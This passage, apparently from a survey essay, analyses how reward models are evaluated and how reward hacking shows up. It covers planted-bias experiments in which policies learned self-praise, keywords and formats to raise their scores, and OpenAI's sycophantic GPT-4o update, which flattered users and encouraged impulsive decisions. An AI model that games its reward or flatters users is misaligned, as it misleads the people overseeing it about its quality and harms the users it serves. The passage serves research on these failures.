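*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest failure. It compared two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing a response, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. Their scores differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. Lai and colleagues then trained the same policy with each model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following.

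Both runs used the same base policy, so the two reward models must have differed in some way that their accuracy didn't reflect. Lai and colleagues think the models differed in the reasons for their choices. In one of their examples, a user has frozen during a presentation, and a reward model correctly chooses the kinder reply, but does so because of its bullet points. When RRM-32B chose correctly, its reasons failed to match a reference explanation in 37% to 62% of cases, depending on the benchmark, compared with 20% to 40% for Qwen3-14B.

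A fixed test can therefore be more informative than a count of correct choices, at least for comparing reward models that will train the same policy. The theorem doesn't rule this out. But the evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the collapse. Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the reasons matched them, and its own reasons had by far the lowest mismatch rate, at most 5.6%. A model's written reasons also may not be what determined its choice. More convincingly, reward models that Lai and colleagues trained to match the reference explanations produced better policies than those trained on the choices alone.

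*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds typos, formatting changes and other alterations to the test data and measures how far the reward model's confidence in the preferred response falls. A drop from 90% to 60% leaves the ranking correct, so an ordinary benchmark that measures only accuracy would miss it. The method covers ten kinds of alteration and can only find weaknesses that at least one of them triggers.

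### Gold models and the biases they share

Gao and colleagues trained a policy against a reward model and scored the result with a separate gold reward model, so they didn't have to infer the effect of training from a benchmark. When the gold model also supplies the training labels, a decline in gold reward is strong evidence that finite data and an imperfect network can create exploitable errors even without biased raters.

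The method says much less about biases in human preferences. If g is the gold model's score, the error that researchers measure is

$$r - g = (r - r^*) - (g - r^*)$$

and any bias that the two models share cancels, as may have happened in UMM-RM's experiments. In the running example, where quality q and confidence c give a proxy reward of q + 0.5c and a true reward of q − 0.4c², such an evaluation could hide a great deal. Suppose a gold model trained on similar data has learned q + 0.4c. By the time 1/β reaches 20, the gold reward has risen by 24 points and the true reward has fallen by 20.

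A fall in the gold reward is therefore stronger evidence of reward hacking than a rise is evidence against it. Even a fall can mislead, because the gold model also makes errors, such as scoring a pothole above a sponge.

Judges from different companies can still make the same errors. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) had language models judge whether summaries were faithful to their source articles. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 89% of the time, while human raters agreed only 73% of the time. The language models matched the human labels in 70% to 74% of cases. Two judges with that accuracy and independent errors would agree only about 60% of the time. Gehrmann takes the high agreement as a sign that the models rely on similar features. Some of the excess agreement may instead come from faulty labels, which would make both models look wrong when both were right.

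Random error in the judge has the opposite effect. It makes the reward models' errors look more correlated than they are, because the same noise enters every model's measured error. If the judge's score is the true quality plus noise η, and reward model i has an error of $e_i$, then its measured error is $e_i - \eta$. Suppose the errors of five reward models and the judge's noise are all independent, each with a variance of 1. Each measured error then has a variance of 2, and any two have a covariance of 1, so their correlation appears to be 0.5. The five independent models therefore appear equivalent to only about 1.7.

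The correction uses two judges, A and B. The researcher measures one reward model's error with judge A and another's with judge B, then takes the covariance:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(e_1 - \eta_A,\ e_2 - \eta_B) = \mathrm{Cov}(e_1, e_2)$$

This holds if the judges' errors are unrelated to each other and to the reward models' errors. In the example, it gives the right answer, zero. Afrin and Shihab simulated a case where the average of several models' scores had an error variance of 0.625. The corrected estimate stayed within 0.002 of that value however noisy the judges were.

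The condition is hard to meet with two language models. If the judges share an error with a variance of 0.5, the estimate comes out 0.5 too high. If the judges and the reward models all overrate confident answers in the same way, the bias cancels from both measurements and the estimate misses it. The correction is more credible when the judges use different kinds of evidence, for example when one is a program that checks answers and the other is a learned judge. It also needs a lot of data. When Afrin and Shihab tried to turn it into a guarantee for real mathematics problems, 80 prompts were far too few for a useful guarantee, and they estimate that they would need about 100,000 pairs of responses.

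### Experiments with planted biases

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by adding a bias themselves, as in the earlier experiments with the keyword "AI" and with verifiers that accepted any answer containing "python". Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using a language model that scores responses against written criteria. They treated its ordinary score as the measure of quality. For the training reward, they added half a point to that score whenever a second judge detected one of four chosen features: particular words, a blessing, praise of the response itself, or a specific format. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy with each bias on two datasets, VerInstruct (instruction following) and HealthBench (health).

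In six of the eight combinations, the policy learned to produce the feature while its ordinary score stalled or fell. No hacking appeared in the other two, blessings on VerInstruct and the format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest the feature was too rare in those settings for the policy to discover, and that much longer training might have changed the result. They didn't test this explanation, but it is plausible because reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses the policy produces.

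The two runs also show that a clean training run is weak evidence that a reward signal is unbiased. Both reward signals had a known bias worth half a point, but a researcher who looked only at the trained policies might have concluded that there was none.

Hacking began at widely different times in the six runs where it occurred. On VerInstruct, it began around step 116 for particular words, 301 for the format and 478 for self-praise. Wang and colleagues relate the timing to how often the feature appeared in good answers early in training. For the first 60 steps, they divided the odds of finding the feature in a successful response by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. A ratio of 1 means no association. Across both datasets, the ratio was between 0.91 and 1.09 for the three runs where hacking began soonest and between 0.53 and 0.86 for the other three.

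Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern makes sense. Training for quality makes features that tend to accompany bad answers rarer, which counteracts a bonus for them, while it adds to the effect of a bonus for features of good answers.

How far optimization pushes a policy toward a reward model's biases in a given run also depends on whether the policy finds the rewarded behavior and can produce it reliably. When asked directly to produce each feature, the policy produced the particular words in all 300 attempts but the format in only 66% of them. On VerInstruct, the format bias was also the only one that spread slowly after hacking began. A more capable policy might exploit the same reward more quickly.

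The trained policies give another reason to be cautious about using language models as judges. On a test of instruction following, the policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without any bonus. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares responses, the self-praising policy scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge was also biased toward the self-praising style.

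Planted biases are usually larger and simpler than natural ones, and half a point is a large reward for a single detectable feature. The ordinary judge may also have had biases that were counted as quality. These studies show well how exploitation develops once a bias exists, but they can't show how common or large such biases are in unmodified reward models.

### The GPT-4o update

Evidence from deployed systems does not rely on planted biases, but it is much less controlled. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

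According to OpenAI's account, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favor agreeable answers.

This incident supports the claim that exploitable biases exist outside the laboratory, even in a widely used product whose developer had strong reasons to avoid them. It is weaker evidence about the exact cause, because OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of user ratings from that of the other changes. The policy was also trained on several reward signals at once, so the incident doesn't directly test what a single reward model can do.

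Adding a reward signal can do harm even when the signal contains new information. In an invented example, the main signal subtracts half a point when the policy agrees with a false belief, and user ratings add one point. The base policy agrees 10% of the time, and β is 0.1. Training on the main signal alone cuts agreement to less than 0.1%. If the developer averages the two signals with equal weight, agreement earns a net bonus of 0.25 points and rises to 58%. With 80% of the weight on the main signal, it falls to 1.5%. User ratings do contain information that hired raters lack, and OpenAI says they are often useful. But they also add their own bias, and giving them weight reduces the weight on the signal that opposed that bias.

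OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good before release, and users who tried the new version in a comparison with the old one seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the release process had no test for sycophancy. The user comparison examined responses from the trained policy, as recommended on the basis of the companion theorem. It still failed, because nobody was measuring sycophancy and because its measure of quality was users' approval, which favored the same behavior as the ratings in the reward.

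### What would refute the claim

Neither a perfect benchmark score nor a gold reward that never falls would refute the claim that a single reward model can't fully eliminate bias and reward hacking. A serious attempt to refute it would start with one reward model for an open-ended task such as counseling, frozen before the test. Several teams would train policies from different model families against it, with far more optimization than anyone would use in a product, and some teams would search for bad responses that score highly. Experts with enough time and access to sources would then judge the responses, which would also be scored on a second measure based on different evidence.

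If quality leveled off in every run but never fell, and nobody could find a feature that the reward model scored too highly, that would be strong evidence against the claim that nobody has yet built a reward model free of systematic bias and reward hacking. The same result on several unrelated tasks would also make it hard to argue that these problems are unavoidable.

A test that finds no exploits wouldn't prove that they have been completely eliminated. If experts check 3,000 randomly chosen responses and find none, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level, and further optimization might make a rare exploit common. To refute the claim that elimination is impossible in principle, someone would have to prove that, on a task too large to check case by case, a learned reward model has no errors that any policy could exploit.

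The claim that developers can't certify a reward model in advance is easier to test. A method would disprove it by correctly predicting, before training, which runs would end in reward hacking, for many new combinations of reward model, base policy and amount of optimization. The method would have to examine the base policy as well as the reward model, since the theorem rules out any test that ignores the base policy.
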